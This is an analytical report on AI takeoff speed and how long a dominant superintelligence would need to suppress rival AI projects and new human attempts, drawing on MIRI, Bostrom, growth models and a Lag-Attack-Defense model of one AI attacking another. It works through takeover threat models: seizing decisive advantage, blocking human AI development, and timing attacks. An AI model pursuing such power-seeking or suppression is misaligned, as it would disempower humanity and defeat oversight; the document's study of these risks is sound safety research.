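# Takeoff speed and how long a dominant AI must suppress rival AI development

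## Why a dominant AI would care about new rivals

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Researchers who worry about such systems mostly ask whether one could take power from humanity. Fewer have considered what would happen afterwards. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. How long that threat would last depends a good deal on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level.

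Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a ...". Soares's first reason for expecting an indifferent AI to destroy people is that it could put the energy and matter they depend on to other uses. The danger of a second superintelligence is a further reason, which would hold even if the first reason failed. The phrase "in principle" limits the claim to the possibility of a dangerous newcomer and implies no particular likelihood.

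Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, repeat the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a superintelligence would prefer that people not create others, because a competitor might force it to share the universe's resources or might even destroy it. They add that the AI does not control when other projects finish, so a young AI might have to act before it is ready. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the shortest version of the argument, which is that even if people could threaten a superintelligence in no other way, they could do it by building a second one with different goals. The threat depends on that difference, since a second AI that wanted the same things as the first would be closer to an ally.

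### Two measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Researchers measure this speed in two main ways, and "slow" means something different in each.

According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. During a takeoff, an AI reaches "crossover" when it does most of the work that goes into making it smarter. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and after that it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence.

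Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if it does not. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling it in four years would require average growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside anything in economic history.

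A slow takeoff in this sense can be over very quickly. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years, which doubles it. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rose from 10% to 100% in five years. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, so by his definition the same five years would be a moderate takeoff. Christiano expects a gap of years, rather than months or decades, between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI. So when two people predict a "slow takeoff", one may mean a few years of rapid change and the other most of a century, and a dominant AI's position would be quite different in the two cases.

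The growth test can also mislead in the opposite direction, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues. AI might improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative. If AI made up 0.3% of the economy and grew tenfold every year while everything else stood still, total output would rise by about 30% over the first two years and then triple in the third. The takeoff would count as fast because no four-year doubling came first, even though AI grew at a steady rate throughout. For the question of rivals, clock time is often the more useful measure because it shows how long other projects have to react, while the growth test shows how far weaker AI has already changed the world by then.

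Nobody has settled which kind of takeoff to expect. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the speed of capability gain as one of the main sources of disagreement among forecasters. It also calls for independent researchers to test takeoff models as adversarially as others test climate models.

### Having an advantage, using it and keeping it

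Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, defines his term "decisive strategic advantage" as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Great capability does not guarantee such an advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity while different parties controlled different copies, so no single actor would hold the combined power. A dominant AI therefore has to be one system, or a group of systems acting as one, that is ahead of every other actor and able to act against them.

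The holder of such an advantage might create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a machine that was almost undetectable in daily life and enforced only a few background conditions, with all sorts of independent agents living under it.

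The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows that having an advantage is different from using it or keeping it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the commenter Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted that the advantage was ever decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and would not have been crippled by losing a few cities. A third commenter thought that domination would have been very hard to keep. The United States did not try to dominate the world this way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

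Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton, partly because it might not share human risk aversion. The commenter Larks illustrated this with a gamble that offers even odds of world hegemony and destruction. The United States would probably have refused such a bet, but an AI without that aversion might think it worthwhile with the resources of the universe at stake.

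Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that mattered most for its security. He added that a singleton might then be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies developed far enough for it to stop challenges from within. That is a large condition here, because people trying to build a new AI under the rule of an old one would be such a challenge. We therefore cannot assume that an AI that gains a decisive lead will keep it permanently.

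### Existing rivals and new human projects

A challenger to the dominant AI could be an existing rival, meaning an AI that is already running or in development, somewhat behind the leader, when the leader becomes dominant. Another company's system that trails by a few months would be an example. A challenger could also come from a new human project, meaning an attempt to build a powerful AI after a dominant one already exists.

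An existing rival is dangerous at once because it already has chips, staff and perhaps a nearly finished system. But the number of such rivals is limited, and each is no longer a danger once the leader stops it, reaches an agreement with it or gets too far ahead for it to catch up. A new human project may have to start with much less, depending on what survived the struggle for power, but it could start at any time. Ten years after a takeover, even if the leader has dealt with every rival that existed on the first day, people who remember how they built the first superintelligence could still try to build another.

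Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in *Instrumental Convergence*, where they list an AI's likely priorities. One is to prevent other projects, including its own developer's, from creating AIs that could compete with it. A separate priority is to make that prevention permanent, either by ending humanity's ability to build competitors or by becoming so strong that competitors no longer matter. An AI could be able to block rival projects while still being far from achieving either form of permanence.

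An AI that made peace with its existing rivals would still face the problem of new human projects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs which had agreed to divide the available resources would not want to renegotiate with each newcomer, so the coalition would have the same motive as a single dominant AI to keep newcomers out. They are responding to people who hope that several superintelligences would hold each other in balance. It is unclear whether the coalition's members could trust each other to act on that motive.

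### What opens and closes the window

The window is the period during which a new human project could still, without interference, produce an AI able to threaten the dominant one. Soares's premise, too, is about a humanity "left unchecked". If a dominant AI watched every large computer on Earth and halted every project in time, no rival would appear, but the window would stay open for as long as the AI had to keep watching. The window therefore lasts as long as the dominant AI must suppress rival development.

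The window in which a dominant AI must suppress rivals opens when it has become dominant while people still have, or could recover, the knowledge and equipment to build another AI. It closes if people lose that ability for good, or if the dominant AI becomes so powerful that no newcomer could harm it, even one that people built unhindered. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the window may not be able to close in the second way, since some attacks may always take substantial resources to defend against. They also set a strict standard of safety, under which no future superintelligence should be able to "even slightly inconvenience" the first. The window would be shorter for an AI that needed only to be sure of surviving.

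The window can close while other AIs still exist. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the commenter SteveG argued that an AI could stay unobtrusive in some niche for tens of thousands of years, and that clearing the world of such systems could be quite involved. Sebastian Hagen replied that the first AI could stay in power without being the only AI, by keeping track of the others and stepping in only if one grew too strong. If Hagen is right, the relevant newcomers are those that could grow into a threat, and they may be far fewer than the total.

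Suppose that a new project, left alone, would need *d* years to produce its AI, and that the dominant AI passes beyond the reach of any newcomer *T* years after the takeover. Only projects that begin in the first *T* − *d* years can finish in time to matter. If *T* is ten and *d* is three, this window lasts seven years. If *T* is two and *d* is three, there is no window. A fast takeoff, which Bostrom also expects to favour a single leading project, should make *T* smaller because the leader improves quickly. It might also make *d* smaller, if a newcomer can develop its AI by the same fast route. The speed of takeoff alone therefore does not determine the length of the window.

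### What the argument assumes

The question of new rivals arises only if an AI gains the upper hand, which is disputed. According to a critical Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (roughly, to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Those earlier events would also determine how many existing rivals a dominant AI had to face.

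An AI that had taken over would care about future rivals only if it had long-term goals, because a system concerned only with finishing today's task would have no stake in what people might build next year. MIRI's researchers expect AIs to have such goals because they see solving problems over a long horizon as essentially the same as pursuing a goal persistently, so companies that train AIs to solve such problems will also get AIs that pursue goals persistently. The AI would fear having to share resources only if more resources always served its goals better. An AI with modest wants would lose little by sharing, though it would still have reason to fear a newcomer that might destroy it.

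The usual argument also assumes that the AI's goals conflict with people's. Soares's essay is about an AI indifferent to humanity, but Christiano, in a comment on it, found it quite plausible that an AI would care about people at least a little. Such concern could matter enormously for how the AI treated people, but it would not necessarily make the AI tolerate new rivals. A benevolent superintelligence might also want to stop people from building a dangerous successor, and Bostrom counts a friendly machine among the possible singletons. If the AI's goals do conflict with people's, people have an added reason to build a challenger on purpose and to hide the attempt.

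Finally, a dominant AI would have reason to care about a newcomer only if the newcomer could do real damage. Soares thinks getting rid of humanity would be easier than building everything to withstand whatever humanity makes next, whereas Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could guard against people with a negligible share of its resources.

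## How a head start turns into a gap in power

Whether a newcomer could do real damage to a dominant AI depends largely on how far apart they are in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single level of capability would give an AI a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it. They suggest that an AI at level 30 might dominate competitors at level 15, but not those only slightly behind. People usually state leads in months, however, and a six-month lead could mean one level or fifteen. Converting a lead in time into a lead in capability requires a growth law, a rule for how capability rises over time. The numbers below illustrate how different growth laws affect the same lead, and are not forecasts.

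### A rival that stays six months behind

Suppose an existing rival follows the same path as the leader, but a time *L* later. The rival is now as capable as the leader was a time *L* ago, so the lead in capability is the leader's capability today divided by its capability a time *L* ago.

If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader has completed *L*/*d* more doublings than the rival, so the ratio between them is 2^(*L*/*d*). (Here *d* is a doubling time, not the length of a project.)

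Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A standard example is the hyperbola *C* = *K*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is the leader's capability, *K* is a constant, *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. A rival that lags by a time *L* has capability *K*/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is (*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*).

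Growth could also level off. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, capability grows almost exponentially at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The table shows what a six-month lead is worth in each case. In the logistic example, capability starts out doubling once a month.

| How capability grows | When | Leader's capability ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | Any time | 1.4 |
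| Doubles every 3 months | Any time | 4 |
| Doubles every month | Any time | 64 |
| Hyperbola | 1 year before *T* | 1.5 |
| Hyperbola | 0.1 year before *T* | 6 |
| Hyperbola | 0.01 year before *T* | 51 |
| Logistic | Long before the ceiling | 64 |
| Logistic | Leader at half the ceiling | 32.5 |
| Logistic | 6 months after that | 2 |
| Logistic | 12 months after that | 1.02 |

Under steady exponential growth, the ratio between the leader and its rival stays the same, however fast both grow. It changes only when the pace of growth changes. Suppose doubling speeds up from once a year to once a month when an AI reaches a certain level, perhaps because it can then do most AI research itself. A leader that is six months ahead reaches that level first and doubles monthly for six months while its rival still doubles yearly, so the ratio climbs from 1.4 to 64. It then stays at 64, because the rival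 has reached the same level and sped up too. If both had sped up on the same day, for instance because both could hire the same AI researchers, the ratio would have stayed at 1.4.

This can happen even if the curve keeps its shape. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI might simply make research ten times faster, so that a decade of progress took a year. With yearly doubling beforehand, a six-month lead would then put a project ahead by a factor of 32 instead of 1.4.

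On the hyperbola, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 51 in less than a year, even though the rival falls no further behind in time. Most of the rise comes in the last few weeks. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and treats *T* as a sign that the formula must fail before that date. It is unclear whether real growth would follow the curve for long enough to reach the large ratios. A more explosive growth law can also give a smaller ratio. The hyperbola in the table assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability. If it were proportional to the cube, the ratio at 0.01 year before *T* would be only about 7, because even more of that curve's rise comes in the final moments.

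If growth levels off, the gap opens and then closes again. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that a leader might hit a bottleneck and let its competitors catch up. In the logistic example, the leader's advantage stays above tenfold until about eleven weeks after it passes half the ceiling. A leader that needed a tenfold advantage to deal with its rival would have to act by then.

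Once both AIs are near the same ceiling, they differ only in the quantity of their resources. Ord writes the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so if efficiency is equal, an AI with three times as many chips has three times as much labour. But Ord distinguishes limits set by the type of hardware, the type of algorithm and the available training data, so an AI that started differently could level off at a different ceiling. The ratio between the two AIs' capabilities would then settle at the ratio of their ceilings.

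All of this assumes that *L* is fixed and the two sides are separate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) does similar arithmetic for national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. If both follow the same hyperbolic law, the larger economy grows faster and its share of the total keeps rising. But a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if those countries traded with one another, because together they would be the larger economy. Rival AI projects that pooled their chips and research might likewise count as one larger competitor.

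Forethought is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival could steal the leader's trained model. If the rival had the skill and chips to use it, the theft could cut *L* to almost nothing overnight, and no growth law produces a gap in power from a lead of zero.

### How long new human projects stay dangerous

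An existing rival keeps improving, so in these examples its lag stays at six months. A new human project has to start from whatever people can still do after the takeover. If the leader improves while people make no progress, every month adds a month to the lag. The ratio can then keep growing even if the leader improves only exponentially.

To see how long this takes, let *r* be the leader's power today divided by the power of the best AI that people could build from what they have today. Let the leader's power grow at the rate *gL*, and let the power of what people could build grow at the rate *gH* (each of these is a single symbol). After *t* years the ratio is *r* × e^((*gL* − *gH*)*t*). Now let *R* be the ratio at which newcomers are harmless. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

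*W* = ln(*R*/*r*) / (*gL* − *gH*)

where *W* is how long it takes the leader to get out of newcomers' reach.

If *r* = 2 and *R* = 1,000, the ratio has to grow 500-fold, which is about nine doublings. If human potential stays constant, *W* is about nine years when the leader's power doubles every year and about nine months when it doubles every month. If the leader's power doubles every year and human potential doubles every two years, the ratio doubles only every two years, so *W* is about 18 years. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 2 and newcomers never become harmless. If human potential grows faster than the leader's power, the ratio falls as people catch up.

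To find how long a project has to start, we still have to subtract the time it needs to build its AI from *W*. A project that needs three years has six years in which to start if *W* is nine years, but no time if *W* is nine months.

*W* depends only weakly on the threshold *R*, because *R* enters through a logarithm. Raising *R* from a thousand to a million adds about ten doublings, so in the yearly example *W* goes from nine years to nineteen. Deciding what counts as harmless is hard, but setting *R* wrong by a factor of ten would shift *W* by only three or four doublings. The difference between the growth rates matters far more when the two are close. If human potential grew at 90% of the leader's rate, *W* would rise from nine years to ninety.

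### What the symbols hide

The formula needs a scale on which "twice as powerful" means something, and capability has no agreed scale. Ord's example is chess, where researchers usually describe computers as improving steadily in Elo points. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. A program 1,000 times as strong as another on that measure is rated 1,200 Elo points higher. Both descriptions are correct, but taking *R* from one scale and the growth rates from the other would give a meaningless *W*.

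The present ratio *r* also combines capability with everything else that makes an actor powerful. A dominant AI might think much better than any AI people could build and still depend on a few data centres, while people controlled most of the world's factories. Then *r* could be close to 1 even though the ratio of capabilities was large. *r* could also vary widely between fields, and a single number averages over them.

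The same difficulty affects *gL*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the rest of the economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. It would occur in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields lagged behind. A leader whose programming ability doubled every month might double its ability to protect a power station only once a year. If newcomers could attack the power station, *W* would depend on the slower rate.

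The formula also treats *gL* as constant, but a short record of growth is a poor guide to future growth. Ord shows that one cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will explode, because that depends on the rate of improvement at all higher levels of capability.

The human growth rate *gH* is probably the biggest simplification. It depends on what knowledge and equipment survive a takeover, and on any useful technology the dominant AI leaves within people's reach. It can be negative. If human potential halved every year while the leader's doubled, *W* would be four and a half years instead of nine.

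The human growth rate, *gH*, also stops applying once people build an AI that can improve itself. That AI might repeat the leader's earlier growth at the same speed, and it would then be an existing rival with a fixed lag. In the monthly example, people start one doubling, or one month, behind the leader. Nine months later they are ten months behind, and a new AI that started growing then would face a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. *W* is therefore also the time the lag takes to become long enough.

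### What decides the growth law

The growth law depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Better AI makes research more productive, and the research produces better AI, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for two possible outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". In a foom, a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the research that follows, and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it leads to a smaller one, and progress slows.

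Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this as a simple condition in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought. It depends on how many times AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. They call this number *r*, but this report calls it ρ because *r* already stands for the power ratio. Software counts as doubling when it improves by an amount as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, twice as many copies means twice as many researchers. If ρ is above 1, each doubling of effort brings more than one doubling of the workforce, and progress speeds up. If ρ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

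In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turn the condition into a model with a fixed supply of chips. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/ρ − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where *p* measures how much a larger workforce helps at any one moment. Their central value for *p* is 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and need chips for experiments. They estimate that ρ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so the doubling time halves only after twenty doublings. Each doubling takes 14% less time if ρ is 3.6, so growth soon looks explosive, and 37% more time if ρ is 0.4.

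The median is sensitive to the adjustments behind it. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate by Epoch AI for image-recognition software. They raise it to about 4 to account for gains in capability and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Each of these steps is larger than the distance between 1.2 and 1, so a moderate error in any of them could change the prediction from acceleration to deceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the feedback could overcome frictions like these, though it describes its evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

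Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If each extra point made research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points would add the equivalent of about 1% more research effort, which they estimate would make algorithms about 1% more efficient again. The loop would then sustain itself, and any return above 15% per point would make progress accelerate without more people or chips.

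The paper puts the actual return at around 9% per point since early 2025. This estimate is based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold gain from using AI that scored about 16 points higher than the company's early-2025 model. The paper says the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the return has been rising, and the paper, published in September 2026, does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

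Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI is good at improving one part of its own development but not another. Suppose training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, total efficiency only about doubles, and further progress depends on improving the other. A spurt like this widens the gap between leader and rival only temporarily. If it made the leader ten times more capable, the ratio would be up to ten times larger until the rival had the same spurt, six months later in the examples above.

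Chips could be a bottleneck of this kind. Some algorithms may help only on larger computers than anyone has built. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the supply of training compute grows. A leader in that position would improve only as fast as it could get more chips, and a rival with access to the same number could catch up.

The loop's speed is also limited. Ord defines "generation time" as the time one cycle takes, from one AI's work to a better AI that can continue it. This may be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for new chipmaking machines. Ord proves that capability can go to infinity by a fixed date only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and thinks it highly unlikely that generation time could become arbitrarily short.

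The limit on how short a generation can be matters for the largest ratios on the hyperbola. At the point where a six-month lead gives a ratio of 51, the next doubling takes less than two days. If a useful generation can't take less than a month and each one doubles capability, capability eventually doubles every month and a six-month lead gives a ratio of 64 from then on. If each generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, the ratio would keep rising, though it would never become infinite. Ord finds a fixed proportional gain per generation quite plausible. That would produce accelerating growth, then very fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

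The height of that plateau is the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden guess that when AI first fully automates AI research, its software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than it could be. They attribute 2 to 6 of these to the gap between AI training and human learning, and the rest to ways of improving on the brain, such as better data and learning algorithms. They also assume that ρ falls steadily as software approaches its limit. If ρ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the remaining doublings, and progress slows from then on.

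For new human projects, a ceiling matters if it stops the leader before the ratio reaches *R*. With *r* = 2 and *R* = 1,000, the leader has to become 500 times as powerful, even if human potential stands still. Six orders of magnitude of improvement in software efficiency could be enough if power rose in proportion, but if power rose only with the cube root of efficiency, the leader would become 100 times as powerful and the ratio would stop at 200. It would stop even lower if some of the improvement had happened before the takeover. The leader would then need another source of strength, such as more chips or factories, to put newcomers out of reach. If people's potential kept growing in the meantime, the ratio would start to fall.

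## Whether the first AI can strike before a second can defend itself

A lead in capability helps against an existing rival only if the leader can use it before the rival can defend itself. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein treat this as a race between an attack and a defence. They ask whether powerful AI will lead to a unipolar outcome, in which one AI holds decisive power, or a multipolar one, in which several share it. They tentatively think the multipolar outcome would be safer for people. The draft seems never to have been published in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's page on Kirk-Giannini lists no journal for it, but marks another paper by the pair as published.

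### The four times

The draft's Lag-Attack-Defense model has two AIs, both of which seek power and can plan for it. It describes their contest with four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI exists until it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
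- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

Takeoff in this sense can end before an AI is superintelligent. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers another actor who has no defence.

Suppose we start the clock when the first AI's takeoff begins. That AI can strike once its takeoff time and its attack time have passed. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready only after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The first AI wins if

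takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 and the second AI is 30 days behind, the first AI strikes 20 days before the second can defend itself. That margin is the same whether takeoff lasts 100 days or 1,000. With a 100-day takeoff, the first AI strikes on day 120 and the second is ready on day 140. With a 1,000-day takeoff, the dates are days 1,020 and 1,040. To be ready in time, the second AI has to defend faster than the first can attack, because it also has to make up the lag.

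In the model, each AI knows whether it is first or second, the first always attacks and the second always defends, and both act as soon as they can. An attack succeeds if the other side's defence is unfinished and fails otherwise. There is only one round, neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do, and they can't bargain.

### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack time and the defence time will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. The simpler way is to rank the three times by length. If defence takes longer than attack, the first AI wins whatever the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the first AI wins before the second has finished takeoff. The first AI therefore wins in four of the six possible orderings. The sample probabilities below are for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of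 days and a defence time about half the attack time.

| Order, longest first | Sample probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

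The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability that the first AI wins, because it also wins in the last two rows if the lag and the defence time together exceed the attack time. Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the long lag, since the orderings in which the lag exceeds the attack time account for 0.91.

The other way is to give each time a probability distribution. If the distributions are normal, the margin (lag plus defence time minus attack time) is also normal, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that the margin is positive. If the average lag is 60, the average attack time 6 and the average defence time 3, that chance is close to 1. If the average lag is 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3, the margin has an average of −12 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the chance is about 0.003.

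The second figure is tiny partly because the example assumes little uncertainty. The standard deviations are only 3 for the lag and the attack time, and 1 for the defence time. Doubling all three would raise the chance of a unipolar outcome from 0.3% to about 8%. Even the doubled values seem too small for events without precedent.

### How takeoff speed comes back in

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude from the cancellation that takeoff time is not causally relevant to whether the outcome is unipolar. But it cancels only because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. If they differ, the condition becomes

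attack time < lag + defence time + (second AI's takeoff time − first AI's takeoff time)

In the example above, the first AI had 20 days to spare. If the second AI takes off 10% faster, it gains 10 days on a 100-day takeoff and still loses. On a 1,000-day takeoff it gains 100 days, finishes before the first AI and could strike first. A longer takeoff therefore makes it easier for a faster follower to catch up. The paper mentions that takeoff times might differ, for instance because making an AI safe slows it down, but it treats them as equal to avoid guessing more numbers.

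A rival might also start preparing its defence before its own AI is ready. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected jump in capabilities could still catch it off guard. Suppose a rival needs 60 days to prepare and notices the leader's takeoff on the first day. If the leader's attack takes 20 days after takeoff, the leader wins only if takeoff lasts less than 40 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend such a head start, with developers finding and fixing a system's weaknesses in advance.

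Takeoff speed also affects how long attack and defence take. An AI that is already superintelligent when it finishes takeoff should need less time for both, which makes a fixed lag more valuable to the first AI. In the paper's example, the attack takes 100, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the second AI would be ready at 101 and the first wins by a margin of 1. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the second AI is ready at 126, so it survives. If both AIs instead became twice as fast, the attack would take 50 and the second AI would not be ready until 76.

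But the lag may not stay fixed. If it shrank in the same proportion as the attack and defence times, the winner would not change. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a shorter lag when many projects are competing, because some will be close behind the leader. They think the lag could be long if capability grows in unpredictable jumps.

An attack may also take some minimum time that greater intelligence cannot shorten. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a superintelligent agent with a regular one in simulated searches for useful actions. The superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast on an easy task and 7.5 times as fast on a hard one. Its own time hardly changed (12 steps and then 13), and its advantage grew because the regular agent wasted more time on the hard task. The paper adds that testing a hypothesis in the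 physical world takes some time however clever the experimenter is. If an attack needed 30 days of such tests, and the rival's lag and defence time came to 18 days, the leader could not strike in time by thinking faster.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that an attack either certainly works or certainly fails. Bostrom gives the example of a one-year takeoff in which AI takes nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its follower reaches crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because relative capability does not affect whether an attack succeeds.

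Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this result disappears if capability affects the odds. They suggest two possible formulas based on the computing power each side spends on the conflict. In one, the leader's chance of success is *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*), where *C*₁ is the leader's computing power, *C*₂ is the rival's, and *m* sets how much the ratio between them matters. If we use capability instead and set *m* to 1, a six-month lead gives the leader a chance of a little under 60% if capability doubles every year, and over 98% if it doubles every month. In the other formula, the chance depends on the difference between the two sides, so a leader that stays twice as capable as its rival becomes more likely to win as both grow.

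### Whether attack is quicker than defence

Drawing on cybersecurity research, the authors provisionally think defence probably takes longer than attack. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can use the flaw that the defender missed. The defender is likely to repel an attack only after finding and fixing most or all of the flaws.

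*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this argument weakens as both sides invest more. In its model, a system has *N* flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds and fixes *D*, which leaves the attacker with an average of *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With ten flaws, for example, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten.

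Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. As both armies grow, the attacker at first benefits from massing troops against weak points, until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was a significant reason France did not extend its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

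It is unclear how much this helps a second AI. The pattern holds when both sides increase their efforts together, but if a leader has found all ten flaws in a rival's software and the rival has fixed only one, the leader can still use the other nine. Software also changes, so the defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure what each side's effort achieves and deliberately leave out the advantage of moving first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein infer that attack is quicker from evidence that it is more effective for the same effort. This is plausible, but a more effective attack is not necessarily a quicker one.

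Even the evidence that attack has the advantage today is disputed. According to a Belfer Center summary of work by the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, the belief is widespread among policymakers but has not been clearly defined or empirically measured.

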